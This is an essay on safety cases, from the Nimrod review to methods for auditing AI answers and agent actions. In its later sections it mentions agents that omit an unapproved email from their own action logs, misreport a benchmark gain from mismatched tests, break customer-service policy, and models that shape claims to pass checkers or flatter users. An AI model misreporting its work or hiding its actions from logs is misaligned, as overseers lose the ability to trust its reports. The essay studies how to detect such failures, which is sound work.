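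The team's parent organisation was preoccupied with money. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave describes how its goal of cutting output costs by 20 per cent in five years drew attention away from airworthiness. In 1998, a review team had warned of low manning, declining experience and general overstretch in the Nimrod force.

Haddon-Cave found that behind the individual lapses was a shared assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believe this will treat a safety case as a collection of documents that confirm what they already know. They will see an open hazard as unfinished paperwork and have little reason to inspect the aircraft.

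Thirty years of flying is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a hazard destroys one aircraft every 30 years on average, at a constant rate, the fleet has a probability of e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent, of going 30 years without such a loss. For the Nimrod, the rate was probably also rising, because the permanent refuelling equipment was only about half as old as the fleet, the RAF had flown the type harder since the late 1990s, and the aircraft were ageing. Haddon-Cave thought that the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call".

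The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* says the review named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. The review's executive summary supports a narrower criticism, in which Haddon-Cave blamed the people who compiled the safety case for missing the best opportunity to find design flaws that long predated it. He also thought such documents could themselves do harm by lulling people into a false sense of security.

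### Haddon-Cave's remedies

Haddon-Cave listed a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases in general. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft produced huge documents, partly to justify their invoices. Authors gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and auditors examined the process used to write a case but not its substance.

Others had already made similar complaints. At Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" without checking what was happening on the ground. Kelly had published a list of seven traps in January 2008. One is the "apologetic safety case", which engineers write once the design is final, to excuse faults that would be too expensive to correct. Another is the claim that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated, supported only by a reference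 to the hazard log. In the Nimrod's hazard log, 40 per cent of the hazards were still open.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended that the Ministry keep them in a different form. He wanted the regulator or the armed services to write them, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He said each should be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", which would give "reasonable confirmation" that risks were as low as reasonably practicable. John McDermid and Kelly had similarly advised him that authors should argue that the risks are controlled, not that the system is safe.

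The Ministry rejected the new name, and the Military Aviation Authority still defines the document as a case that the system is safe. The name was probably the least important part of the proposal. Involving crews and mechanics would have dealt directly with most of the errors in the table. His suggestion that a regulator might write the case is harder to defend, since the regulator would be judging its own work and the operator's managers would miss the understanding that Barrell hoped offshore managers would gain. The review has still had a long influence, and ONR gives its nuclear inspectors an appendix on the Nimrod shortcomings and traps.

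### Leveson and Wassyng against safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began to study safety cases while advising the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were proposing them as the answer to the industry's problems. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued against basing American regulation on safety cases. She summarised her reasons in a mailing-list discussion of a newspaper article, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014).

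Leveson's first objection is confirmation bias. An author who has to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and a reviewer who reads the argument is likely to follow the same line of thought. She said that most published safety cases she had seen were incorrect. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research finding that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

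Leveson prefers prescriptive regulation based on experience. In a later message she argued that a company following a required process does not choose what to tell the regulator, so confirmation bias cannot affect the result. Peter Ladkin, of the University of Bielefeld, asked why, if the bias is such a problem, the engineers who certify civil aircraft don't suffer badly from it.

A required process can stop a company from leaving out an unfavourable test, but it cannot remove judgement from the steps that need it. The Nimrod project team had a list of hazards and a scale for rating them, and still chose the wrong rating for H73. Another contributor to the discussion called this the one real scientific disagreement. The contributor treated it as settled that safety cases are no substitute for competent review and increase the need for reviewers who try to prove the author wrong.

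Leveson's second and third objections concern regulators. If companies may argue for safety in any way they like, their regulator needs experts in every possible method, and she doubted that many such people exist or would work for a government salary. A European regulator told her that the systems in his industry were too complex for his staff to understand, so they relied on companies' probability calculations. She asked how they could tell whether the calculations were reasonable, and he had no answer.

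Staffing also differs greatly. Norway had about 100 people checking 105 offshore installations, and Britain had about as many inspectors as rigs. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. Leveson concluded that an American safety case regime would decay until it had no adequate oversight. This is a strong argument against introducing such a regime without hiring more people, but a weaker one for prescriptive rules, because Britain's offshore inspectorate was also badly understaffed when it enforced detailed rules before Piper Alpha.

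She also pointed out that the industries with the best accident records, such as civil aviation, rely on prescription. The Military Aviation Authority, however, says that commercial aviation applies safety case principles through separate arguments by the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline. In its view, this division works because commercial flying takes place in a clearly defined, stable and well-understood setting. Such a setting probably suits prescribed rules too, because they draw on decades of experience that a new kind of system lacks. Tracy White, an engineer in the same discussion, objected that prescription encourages people to say a system is safe because they did x, y and z, without explaining why those steps are enough for that particular project.

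In 2010, Alan Wassyng and colleagues made a related argument against safety cases for software. As Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) summarise it in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, engineers would do better to develop and follow highly prescriptive standards for each field, with stronger review and inspection, as civil engineers do. Companies would then not each have to invent an argument, and regulators would not have to judge each one afresh. Someone would still have to work out why the standard is adequate, but a committee could do that once for the whole field. Rushby's proposal to use guidelines as templates for assurance cases is close to a compromise between the two positions.

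### Fallacies in published safety arguments

Leveson's remark that most published safety cases are incorrect is based on her own reading. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Holloway and Knight, 2012) is more systematic. The researchers found eight publicly available arguments, from fields including air traffic management, railways and nuclear engineering, and examined three of them closely. Two came from Eurocontrol, one on the reduced vertical separation described earlier and one on the whole of European airspace. The third was about a radioactive waste repository in a clay formation.

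They judged the frequency of fallacies in the three cases to be significant, and the same kinds recurred. They organised these kinds into a checklist for authors and reviewers. Three cases are too few to estimate how common fallacies are in general, and organisations that publish their arguments may not be typical.

*Technical Note RVS-RR-02-03* describes one gap in the Eurocontrol separation case in detail. Many aircraft carry a collision avoidance system, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. According to the note, Eurocontrol showed at most that the reduced separation would meet its safety target without this equipment, and assumed that it would also do so with it. To prove the second point, an analyst would divide encounters between aircraft into classes and calculate

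total risk = Σ R(Tᵢ) × P(Tᵢ),

where R(Tᵢ) is the risk with the equipment in class Tᵢ and P(Tᵢ) is the share of encounters in that class. The safety case contained no such calculation.

Some invented figures show why the step needs one. Suppose every encounter carries 10 units of risk without the equipment. With it, the risk falls to 2 units in 90 per cent of encounters but rises to 100 in the rest, perhaps because its instructions conflict with a controller's. The average risk per encounter is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.8 units, so the equipment increases risk overall even though it reduces it in most encounters.

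### How much evidence there is that safety cases work

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins work at the University of York, where much of safety-case practice originated, and they describe the evidence for its value as weak. The main study they found, which Rinehart and colleagues carried out for NASA in 2017, collected seven claims made for assurance cases, including that they organise information better than conventional methods and offer a more efficient route to certification. The study relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners, and the literature contained very little systematic testing. Habli and colleagues consider accounts of successful projects that used safety cases to be little more than detailed anecdotes.

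Accident figures don't settle the dispute either. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, a reply on the US Chemical Safety Board's website, argues that published North Sea data contradict one of Leveson's boldest statements, and that her paper contains useful warnings but does not show that safety cases fail. But offshore accidents fell while the authorities were also hiring more inspectors and companies were responding to the Cullen report. Leveson adds that Britain had an unusually good safety record long before it had safety cases.

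Better evidence would be hard to collect. Serious accidents are rare, so a comparison might need many years of operation, and few companies would pay to assure the same system twice. Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety activities also lack good evidence. They think researchers should ask whether and when safety cases work better than the alternatives.

Habli and colleagues outline a study that would compare three ways of justifying aircraft software: a GSN safety case, a detailed hazard log, and the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would first use surveys, interviews and observation to assess how well engineers understood how the software could contribute to accidents. They would then count safety incidents over five years. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference for ordinary wheel-braking software but reduce incidents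 for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft autonomously. If so, Leveson could be right about airliners and her critics right about newer systems.

Evidence that safety cases help reviewers find faults is similarly limited. The fallacy survey and the review of DeepMind's argument both found real faults in written arguments, but neither compared its results with what equally skilled people would have found in the same time by reading test reports or inspecting the system. For the Nimrod, spending an hour inspecting the bay with a mechanic might have been more useful than any diagram.

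### What AI developers have taken and left out

The thin evidence matters for AI because the early papers on AI safety cases justified the idea largely by its use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that this justification holds only if AI developers adopt the methods along with the name. They find that developers have adopted the definition, the notations and the idea of a structured argument, but have mostly left out the risk management that is supposed to produce the argument's content.

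In established practice, engineers identify hazards at the start of a project, remove those they can, reduce the others and record each one in a log. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the safety work continues until the system goes out of service. Papers on AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished model. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not just because nothing went wrong in testing.

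Their criticism resembles Kelly's criticism of the "apologetic" safety case. A company that has already trained an expensive model has a strong incentive to argue around a fault instead of starting again. If developers considered the hazard earlier, they could change the training data or choose a different design.

Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model's ability to help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Part of this ability comes from the training data, which is too large for developers to remove every dangerous passage. Developers can train the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, and add another safeguard for requests that still get through. The feedback training may also make the model more inclined to flatter its users, and somebody has to decide whether to accept that.

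The York critique is fairer to some papers than to others. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that a few AI researchers briefly discuss development and monitoring. They also object to a proposal that reviewers read "risk cases" alongside safety cases, because the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases. But Haddon-Cave proposed the risk case as a replacement for the safety case. A second document giving reasons to think a system is dangerous would serve a different purpose, and might help counter confirmation bias.

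Habli co-wrote both York papers, and the earlier one weakens the later. Even if AI developers copied the established methods faithfully, they would be using methods whose benefits nobody has measured well. The case for copying them rests more on specific failures such as the Nimrod's, where people did the hazard analysis badly and the results are known.

Feakins and colleagues also have difficulty with extreme risks. Engineers usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity, so if the severity of human extinction is infinite, even a tiny probability gives an infinite risk. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the principle of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable eases this problem, because a developer may stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than they gain. But if the harm is infinite, so is the gain from any reduction in its probability, and no precaution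 is too expensive. The principle can guide a decision only if someone first assigns the catastrophe a finite severity.

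## From a case about a system to a record about one AI answer

Much of the early research on safety cases for AI concerned components with one fixed job, such as finding pedestrians in a camera image. Engineers train such a component on labelled examples instead of programming its rules. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes six stages for building the component's safety case: setting the scope, writing the safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At the end of each stage, the engineers fill in a GSN argument pattern with the evidence from that stage.

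In one AMLAS example, a self-driving car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions. To make this requirement measurable for a trained model, the engineers specify that any box the model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10 per cent larger in each dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. A model that drew no boxes would meet this requirement, so the case needs others too. AMLAS also leaves open whether the original requirement was right. Engineers assume that it was in the component's safety case and have to justify it in the safety case for the whole car. The work is substantial even for one component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to an emergency braking system, counts 34 items of evidence that the process produces.

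Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no such fixed job. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues observe in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) that safety cases for these models mostly concern what a model can do, separately from any product that uses it. They want developers to connect these arguments to others about specific uses and the wider system.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies the capability approach to cyberattacks. The developer starts with the least demanding attacks that could do serious harm, because a model that cannot help with those probably cannot help with harder ones. In one such attack, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit software weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer then chooses test tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the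 solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system. Finally, the developer measures whether the model raises the non-expert to the next tier of skill, that of a cybersecurity apprentice.

The argument also depends on the claims that the developer has found the attacks that matter and that the tasks represent them well. Nobody can test for kinds of attack that do not exist yet, so for those the template relies on monitoring after release and a procedure for revising the case. In 2024, developers relied largely on arguments of this kind, that a model is unable to cause the harm. Once a model can do the test tasks, its developer has to argue instead that safeguards prevent the harm, or that the model will behave well despite being able to cause it.

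Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain why these cases go out of date quickly. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and when a company builds on another firm's model, that firm may change it. A worked example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), about a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp, therefore limits its top claim to the next three months. (An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as editing files or sending emails.) The claim is that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm in that period, including after any updates, is less than 1 in 10,000. Such a claim does not establish whether a particular change the agent made to a program was correct.

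### What changes for a single answer

A claim-argument-evidence (CAE) record has to address that narrower question, and there may be many of these records. A company writes one safety case for a system and may revise it for years, whereas a language model can produce thousands of answers a day. Google DeepMind's outside reviewers spent four person-months on one argument. If a company's model gives 10,000 answers a day, checking each for even one minute takes 167 hours, which would occupy about 21 people working eight-hour days. Each record must therefore be quick to make, and software has to do much of the checking.

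An answer can also go out of date within minutes. If a coding agent reports that all the tests pass, the next edit to the program may make the report false. In *Assay*, Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026) tie each such claim to a digital fingerprint of the code it covers and everything that code depends on, so the claim expires when any of this changes.

The most serious difference is that the system under review may write its own record. Qian and Ge (2026), in *From Output Quality to Auditability*, point out that the claims, citations and logs in a model's output come from the model or its activity, and may take whatever form satisfies the checker. This can happen without any intent to deceive. If developers train a model to give answers that pass a citation checker, it may learn to make claims that are easy to cite and leave out those that are not.

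Safety cases have a milder form of the same problem, because the operator or manufacturer usually writes them. BAE Systems did not disclose how many of the Nimrod's hazards it had left unresolved. But a mechanic could have inspected the aircraft's insulation without relying on the paperwork. A reviewer of an AI answer may have no evidence to inspect except text that the model supplied.

### The fields of a record

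Qian and Ge propose a structure for these records that they call a verification graph:

A = (C, E, L, D, P, M).

They illustrate it with an invented report by a research agent. The agent has tried a new method on MATH, a set of mathematics problems for testing language models. The new method scores 58.1 and the baseline, the older method used for comparison, scores 52.3, so the agent reports an improvement of 5.8 points.

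| Letter | Contents | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| C | Claims, each small enough to check separately, with any remaining risks attached | c₁: the method scores 58.1 on its test; c₂: the baseline scores 52.3 on its test; c₃: the difference is a gain of 5.8 |
| E | Items of evidence, with their source and time where these apply | e₁ and e₂: the log lines with the two scores; e₃ and e₄: the settings that name each test; e₅: identifiers for the runs and the code |
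| L | Links between evidence and claims, which mark support, contradiction, context or replacement by something newer | e₁ supports c₁; e₂ supports c₂ |
| D | Dependencies between claims, such as prerequisites, comparisons and totals | c₃ compares c₁ with c₂ |
| P | Provenance, such as tool calls, changes to the data, settings and execution logs | How each run produced its score |
| M | The costs of making the record, checking it, and finding out how far to trust the checks | About three seconds to find a mismatch in the settings; about 40 minutes of processor time to repeat the run |

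C and E hold the claims and the evidence, while L and D hold only an outline of the argument. The link "e₁ supports c₁" gives no reason, though the reason is obvious here because the log line contains the score. The step from c₁ and c₂ to c₃ needs a stated reason, and none of the six components is reserved for it. An author would have to write it as a further claim in C or attach it to c₃ as a risk.

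*Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) leaves more room for reasoning. It concerns official decisions, such as eligibility for a public benefit, and treats each AI-assisted step as a claim. Its graph has separate elements for claims, rules, evidence, assumptions, inferences and uncertainty, and ordinary code rejects any graph that breaks the rules before it enters the official record. Assumptions must be flagged for a person to review, whereas GSN lets an author leave an assumption unsupported without anyone's approval.

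A verification graph also needs an audit specification, S, which someone should settle before the check begins. S states the property under review, the evidence that counts, the period and field concerned, the available checkers and the risk that the reviewer will tolerate. Its role for one answer is roughly that of the stated use and environment in a safety case. A scientist might care most about whether others can repeat the result, and a regulator about where the data came from, so they could reach different verdicts on the same record without either being wrong.

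### Two correct scores from different tests

Both scores in the example are right, but they come from different sets of problems. The setting for the new method is "test", and the setting for the baseline is "test_v1", a stale or mismatched version. The reported gain therefore mixes two things:

reported gain = (method on test − baseline on test) + (baseline on test − baseline on test_v1).

The first bracket is the real improvement, and the second is the effect of changing the test. If the baseline would score 57.0 on the newer test, the real improvement is 1.1 points, and the other 4.7 come from the change of test. If the baseline would score 60.0, the new method is 1.9 points worse. The agent's report would be the same in both cases.

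Ordinary citations would not reveal the fault. The agent could attach a reference to each score, and a reader who followed both would find those numbers in the logs. The subtraction is also correct. A more diligent reader might spend 40 minutes rerunning the new method and would still only confirm its score of 58.1.

The fault is in an unstated side-claim that the two scores are comparable. Qian and Ge do not use the term "side-claim". They attach the risk of an invalid baseline to c₃, and the risk becomes active when e₃ and e₄ differ. In safety-case terms, the mismatch is an undercutting defeater, because the new method may still be better, but we cannot conclude that from these two scores.

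A program can catch this mismatch only if someone recorded the settings and knew that they had to agree. A fair comparison also requires the same scoring rules and the same number of attempts at each problem, and the example's record contains no check on either. Like an engineer's list of hazards, an author's list of conditions for a fair comparison may be incomplete. If the agent typed the settings into the record itself, it could wrongly enter "test" for both runs, whereas a program that copied the settings from the runs would preserve the difference. Qian and Ge offer a research agenda rather than a tested system, so their example shows how a record could expose such a fault but not how often it would.

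### Auditable claims about an agent

When an agent acts on someone's behalf, people often want to know whether its actions followed a rule. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, consider a firm that says "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. The statement sounds checkable, but it names no period, no version of the policy and no records that would settle it. Under their definition, a claim about an agent is auditable when someone has specified, before any verdict:

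- the policy and its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records required, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them;
- the rule for deciding the verdict.

Zhao and colleagues rewrite the firm's statement as a claim that whenever the agent emailed an attachment outside the firm in March 2026, the email met version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires a signed-in person to approve, in advance, a permission that names the recipient and gives the attachment's digital fingerprint. The three records are the agent's log of its actions, an authorization server's log of the permissions, and a mail gateway's log of every delivery.

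The verdict can be "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". The table gives the findings of Zhao and colleagues for four emails, all invented for teaching.

| Email | What the records contain | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | An advance permission; all three records agree on the recipient and attachment | Met the policy |
| tx-23 | A confirmation in the agent's chat window and a delivery, but no permission in the server's complete log | Violated the policy |
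| tx-31 | No permission in the agent's log; the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable |
| An extra email | A delivery from the agent's account that the agent's log omits; a person may have used the same account | Undecidable |

The violation in tx-23 alone contradicts the claim about March. The user may well have approved the email in the everyday sense by clicking a button in the chat window, but the agent's own interface recorded that click, and P-7 requires a permission from the server. Even without tx-23, the claim would lack support until someone had matched every delivery in March to a permission.

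The extra email shows the weakness of a record that the agent writes about itself. The agent's log had a valid signature, but a signature only authenticates the entries in the log and cannot reveal one that the agent never wrote. Zhao and colleagues give a short proof that uses two versions of March with identical agent logs. In one, every email had a permission. In the other, the agent also sent an email without permission and left it out of the log. A rule that uses only the agent's log must give the same verdict for both versions, and "supported" would be wrong for the second, so no sound rule can return "supported" from that log alone. A second record that the agent does not control, such as the gateway's, can distinguish the two versions.

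Zhao and colleagues have not tested the method, but they cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into logs kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain, which links each entry to the previous one to expose later edits, flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The proof concerns logs of actions, but a similar limit applies to a record of one written answer. If a model chooses all the evidence in the record, a reviewer can check whether each item supports its claim but cannot tell whether the model left out contrary evidence it had found.

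A record can also exist without containing what a reviewer needs. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests whether the records in 64 artificial cases, some with parts missing or damaged, are enough to establish facts such as who acted and under what authority. A check that looked only for an activity log overstated what the records established in 75 per cent of cases. Solozobov's own method, which looks for each required fact, never did so, though its average accuracy was only 56.25 per cent. Solozobov also determined the correct answers when building the cases, so the figures are weak evidence of how often real records fall short.

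### A ledger of evidence from 456 runs

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) combines the results of several checking methods in an "assurance ledger". Each entry is an obligation, which consists of a requirement, the exact system it applies to, and the kind of evidence that would be enough. An exact contract is met only if the requirement holds in every run of the system, under stated assumptions. A suite contract is met if, in a named set of test runs, the requirement came into play and was never violated. A risk contract is met if the probability of a violation is below a limit. The ledger marks each obligation as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed.

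Huang tried this on 456 recorded runs in which an agent handled telephone customers' problems. The benchmark's scoring, which is based mainly on the outcome, failed 231 runs. Adding a program that checked 19 rules drawn from the company's policy raised the number of runs with a suspected fault to 391. Adding a simple check on the agent's reasons raised it to 401, and adding a statistical model that predicts failure from the early part of a run raised it to 407. Huang does not treat the other 49 runs as compliant, because they could contain faults that none of these methods was designed to detect.

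One run resembles the mismatched scores. The agent looked up a customer's data use, found that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, and said that plenty was left. It then charged $2 for an extra gigabyte. The agent had its facts right, and the sale broke none of the rules in the rule checker. The check on reasons flagged the sale because the only reason to sell more data would have been that the allowance had run out, and it had not.

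A requirement can be established for one system but not for another. One rule forbids the agent to restore a telephone line after it has seen that the contract has ended. The agent broke this rule in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied, and the benchmark rewarded 22 of those 30. Huang then specified a gate that blocks calls to restore a line in this situation, and a replay confirmed that it would have blocked all 30. The ledger marks the rule as not established for the original system, but as established for a system with the gate, provided that every relevant call goes through it.

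Even a clean result on the test runs has limited force. The agent obeyed another rule in all 456 runs, but these were four attempts at each of 114 tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to go alike. If the tasks count as the independent units, the 95 per cent upper limit on the violation rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/114) ≈ 2.6 per cent.

Treating all 456 runs as independent would give 0.66 per cent, which is too optimistic.

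### Where the proposals come from

These proposals look alike, but only some derive from safety cases. Moghaddam takes the structure of claims and evidence from GSN and cites its 2011 standard. Huang cites Kelly's thesis, GSN and AMLAS, but objects that the notations leave the analyst to decide how far a piece of evidence reaches. The ledger is meant to make that explicit. Solozobov calls assurance cases the closest conceptual predecessor of DEMM-Bench, which applies the idea to the evidence for single decisions. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) calls them the closest precedent for its approach to AI agents. It warns that assurance cases assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and changes that people manage, and that agents undermine all three assumptions.

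Zhao and colleagues mention safety cases mainly to draw a contrast. A developer makes the argument in a safety case, whereas a third party checks an auditable claim against records. They take their definition from professional auditing. Under the international standard ISAE 3000, an auditor asks before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and the necessary evidence can be obtained. Moghaddam, Huang, and Zhao and colleagues do not cite Weaver, who asked a closely related question in research on software arguments. Qian and Ge cite no work on safety cases, but their graph has most of the same parts.

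Other researchers start from Toulmin, and Vink and colleagues use his six parts of an argument directly. *Odyssey* (2026) describes a program that asks a language model for a "Toulmin ticket" containing a claim, grounds, warrant, qualifier and rebuttal. The tickets were complete in all seven trials, but the program still held them for review, because a complete ticket shows only that a person can inspect the argument. Tiwari and colleagues combine Toulmin with methods for recording how software was built. They treat a test result as the grounds and the code's digital fingerprint as the warrant. This warrant is weak because it establishes that the test ran on this version of the code, but not that passing the test is enough to show that the code works.

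Another group of papers builds on provenance research, including PROV, a web standard for recording which people, activities and materials produced an item. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, connect an agent's conclusions to the files, actions and checks behind them, and *Soei* (2026) does something similar for teams of coding agents. *PaperTrail* (2026) uses the term provenance for a different task, matching the claims in an answer to claims and evidence in research papers. Provenance can establish where an item came from, but that does not ensure that a conclusion drawn from it is sound. In the MATH example, the origin of both scores was clear, but the conclusion did not follow from them.

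The strictest model is proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a mathematical proof that it obeys a safety policy, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. *PAGR* (2026) applies this idea to facts that software infers from retrieved documents, accepting a fact only if it comes with a certificate that a program can check. According to PAGR, *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) covers the ordinary computation around a language model. A certificate gives a much firmer guarantee than a citation, but only for what someone has stated formally. It could prove that 58.1 minus 52.3 is 5.8, but the comparison between the two methods would still be misleading.

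## How a record is made from a model's output

There are three main ways to make a CAE record. A program can extract claims and evidence from a finished answer, the model can write its answer and the record together, or other software can record the model's work as it happens. The method determines which system writes the record, and so how much of it a reviewer has to take on trust.

### Extracting claims from a finished answer

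*PaperTrail* describes a system that answers researchers' questions about a set of scientific papers and then works out how each answer relates to them. It has three stages:

1. Before anyone asks a question, a language model goes through each paper paragraph by paragraph and lists its claims. The prompt contains ten example claims and asks for claims that are small, faithful to the text, checkable and understandable on their own. A cheaper program then compares each claim with the paper's sentences and keeps the most similar ones as possible evidence. The result is a file of claims, each with its evidence and its place in the paper.
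2. When a user asks a question, one model writes an answer without any instructions about structure. A second model splits the answer into claims and the evidence offered for them, and ordinary code finds where each one appears in the text.
3. The system selects the paper claims that are relevant to the question, and a model pairs them with answer claims that mean the same thing. A program then flags any evidence in the answer that differs too much from the evidence in the papers.

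The resulting record shows which claims in the answer have a match in the papers, which have none, and which relevant claims from the papers the answer left out. Ordinary citations cannot show omissions, because each citation is attached to a sentence in the answer.

The program measures similarity by turning each passage into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that this shows whether two passages are about the same thing, not whether one supports the other. A paper that finds a treatment effective and a paper that finds it useless can both be rated very similar to the claim that it works. *PaperTrail* reduces this risk by having a language model choose the final passages from the papers. The warning flag, however, depends on similarity alone, so an answer that reversed a paper's finding might not trigger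 it. The developers chose the flag's threshold after trying five examples.

The developers tested their claim extraction on 50 passages from each of two existing collections. They counted an extracted claim as correct if it meant almost exactly the same thing as a claim in the collection.

| Collection | Who wrote or marked the reference claims | Extracted claims that matched a reference claim (precision) | Reference claims that the system found (recall) |
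|---|---|---|---|
| SciClaimHunt, paragraphs from research papers | An older language model | 69% | 62% |
| BioClaimDetect, biomedical abstracts | Human annotators | 63% | 88% |

The precision figures are probably too low, because neither collection lists every claim in its passages. When the developers looked at the unmatched claims from the biomedical abstracts, most were valid. The 88 per cent figure is more informative, and means the system missed about one in eight of the claims that people had marked. Neither test covered the later stages, so the figures don't measure how often the system matches a claim to the right evidence.

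In this approach, one model writes the answer and a different model extracts the record from it. Reviewers can therefore make a record for any text, including one from a model they cannot modify, but they depend on the extracting model to read the answer correctly. When a claim has no match, the answer may be wrong, or the system may have failed to extract the relevant claim from the paper. The developers acknowledge that users cannot easily tell which. In their study, Gemini models both wrote the answers and extracted the claims, so the answering and extracting models might misread a passage in the same way.

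### Claims that lose their context or go missing

An extracted claim can repeat the answer's words and still change their meaning. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) give the example of John Smith defending government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. If the extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations", a fact-checker might find that Smith opposes regulating AI or healthcare and mark the claim false, even though the original sentence was true.

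Lost context can also make a claim look better supported than it is. Suppose an answer describes a person named Miller as the architect of a president's immigration policies, and the extracted claim is "Miller has been described as an architect". A search might find a different Miller who designs buildings. The record would then mark the claim as supported, even though the evidence is about the wrong person.

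People often disagree about how much context a claim needs, so Metropolitansky and Larson test whether the missing context matters. A model rewrites the claim with as much context as possible, and a program searches separately for evidence for the short and long versions. The omission is harmful if only one version is supported, or if the evidence for the short version does not support the long one. They compared four extraction methods on answers from Microsoft Copilot. With each method, between 78 and 81 per cent of claims passed, so about one in five had lost important context.

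The same study measured omissions by dividing each sentence into pieces of information. The researchers' own method, Claimify, captured 88 per cent of the checkable pieces, and VeriScore captured 56 per cent. DnD captured 92 per cent but also included about four fifths of the uncheckable material, such as the word "iconic" in a sentence about the American flag. All four methods tested used GPT-4o, so newer models might do better.

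If a sentence is ambiguous and the surrounding text does not settle its meaning, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence crediting AI with progress in renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at two companies. It could mean that both companies made progress in both fields, or that each made progress in one. Dropping the sentence avoids checking a claim that the author never made, but someone who reads only the list of claims will not know that the sentence existed. Claimify labels such sentences as impossible to disambiguate, and a good record would keep that label.

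### Splitting too finely or too coarsely

Extraction methods usually aim for small claims because one part of a sentence can be true and another false, but it is hard to say when to stop dividing. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which clearly contains two claims but could be divided further, even down to "California exists".

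*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments" to show the problems with splitting text into claims too finely or too coarsely. A method that splits it very finely produces the claim "France has a population of 64.5 million", which omits the date and the exclusion. VeriScore keeps the sentence whole, so if only the year is wrong, the entire claim counts as false and the record does not show which part is wrong.

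TriQua stores the central fact with separate qualifiers for the date and the exclusion. A checker sees all three together but can mark each one right or wrong. If only the year is wrong, TriQua scores the sentence two out of three, where VeriScore would score it zero. The partial score is useful for measuring how accurate a long text is, but less so for someone relying on the figure for 2026, who needs the year to be right.

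*The Warrant Gap* (2026) handles lost context differently. It splits the claim by questions such as who, what and when, finds evidence for each part, and then scores that evidence again against the full claim. This avoids having a model rewrite the parts to restore their context, a step that could introduce new errors.

Splitting a statement too little can also cause errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when a system treated a statement with several parts as a single unit, it tended to accept all of it on evidence for only some parts. For example, it might accept the claim that a drug is safe and effective on evidence only that the drug is effective.

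It may be better not to split short claims when the evidence is already supplied. Liu and colleagues compared TriQua with a model that judged each claim whole. With the largest model tested, judging claims whole scored 86.2 out of 100 and TriQua scored 85.9. With a smaller model, the scores were 87.6 and 83.5. TriQua did worse partly because it rejected a claim if it judged any part unsupported, so one mistake about a part could cause a wrong verdict. The test did not involve searching for evidence, where smaller claims might help. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers the hypothesis that splitting helps only when each part has its own matching evidence and the verdicts on the parts are reliable.

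### Writing the answer and the record together

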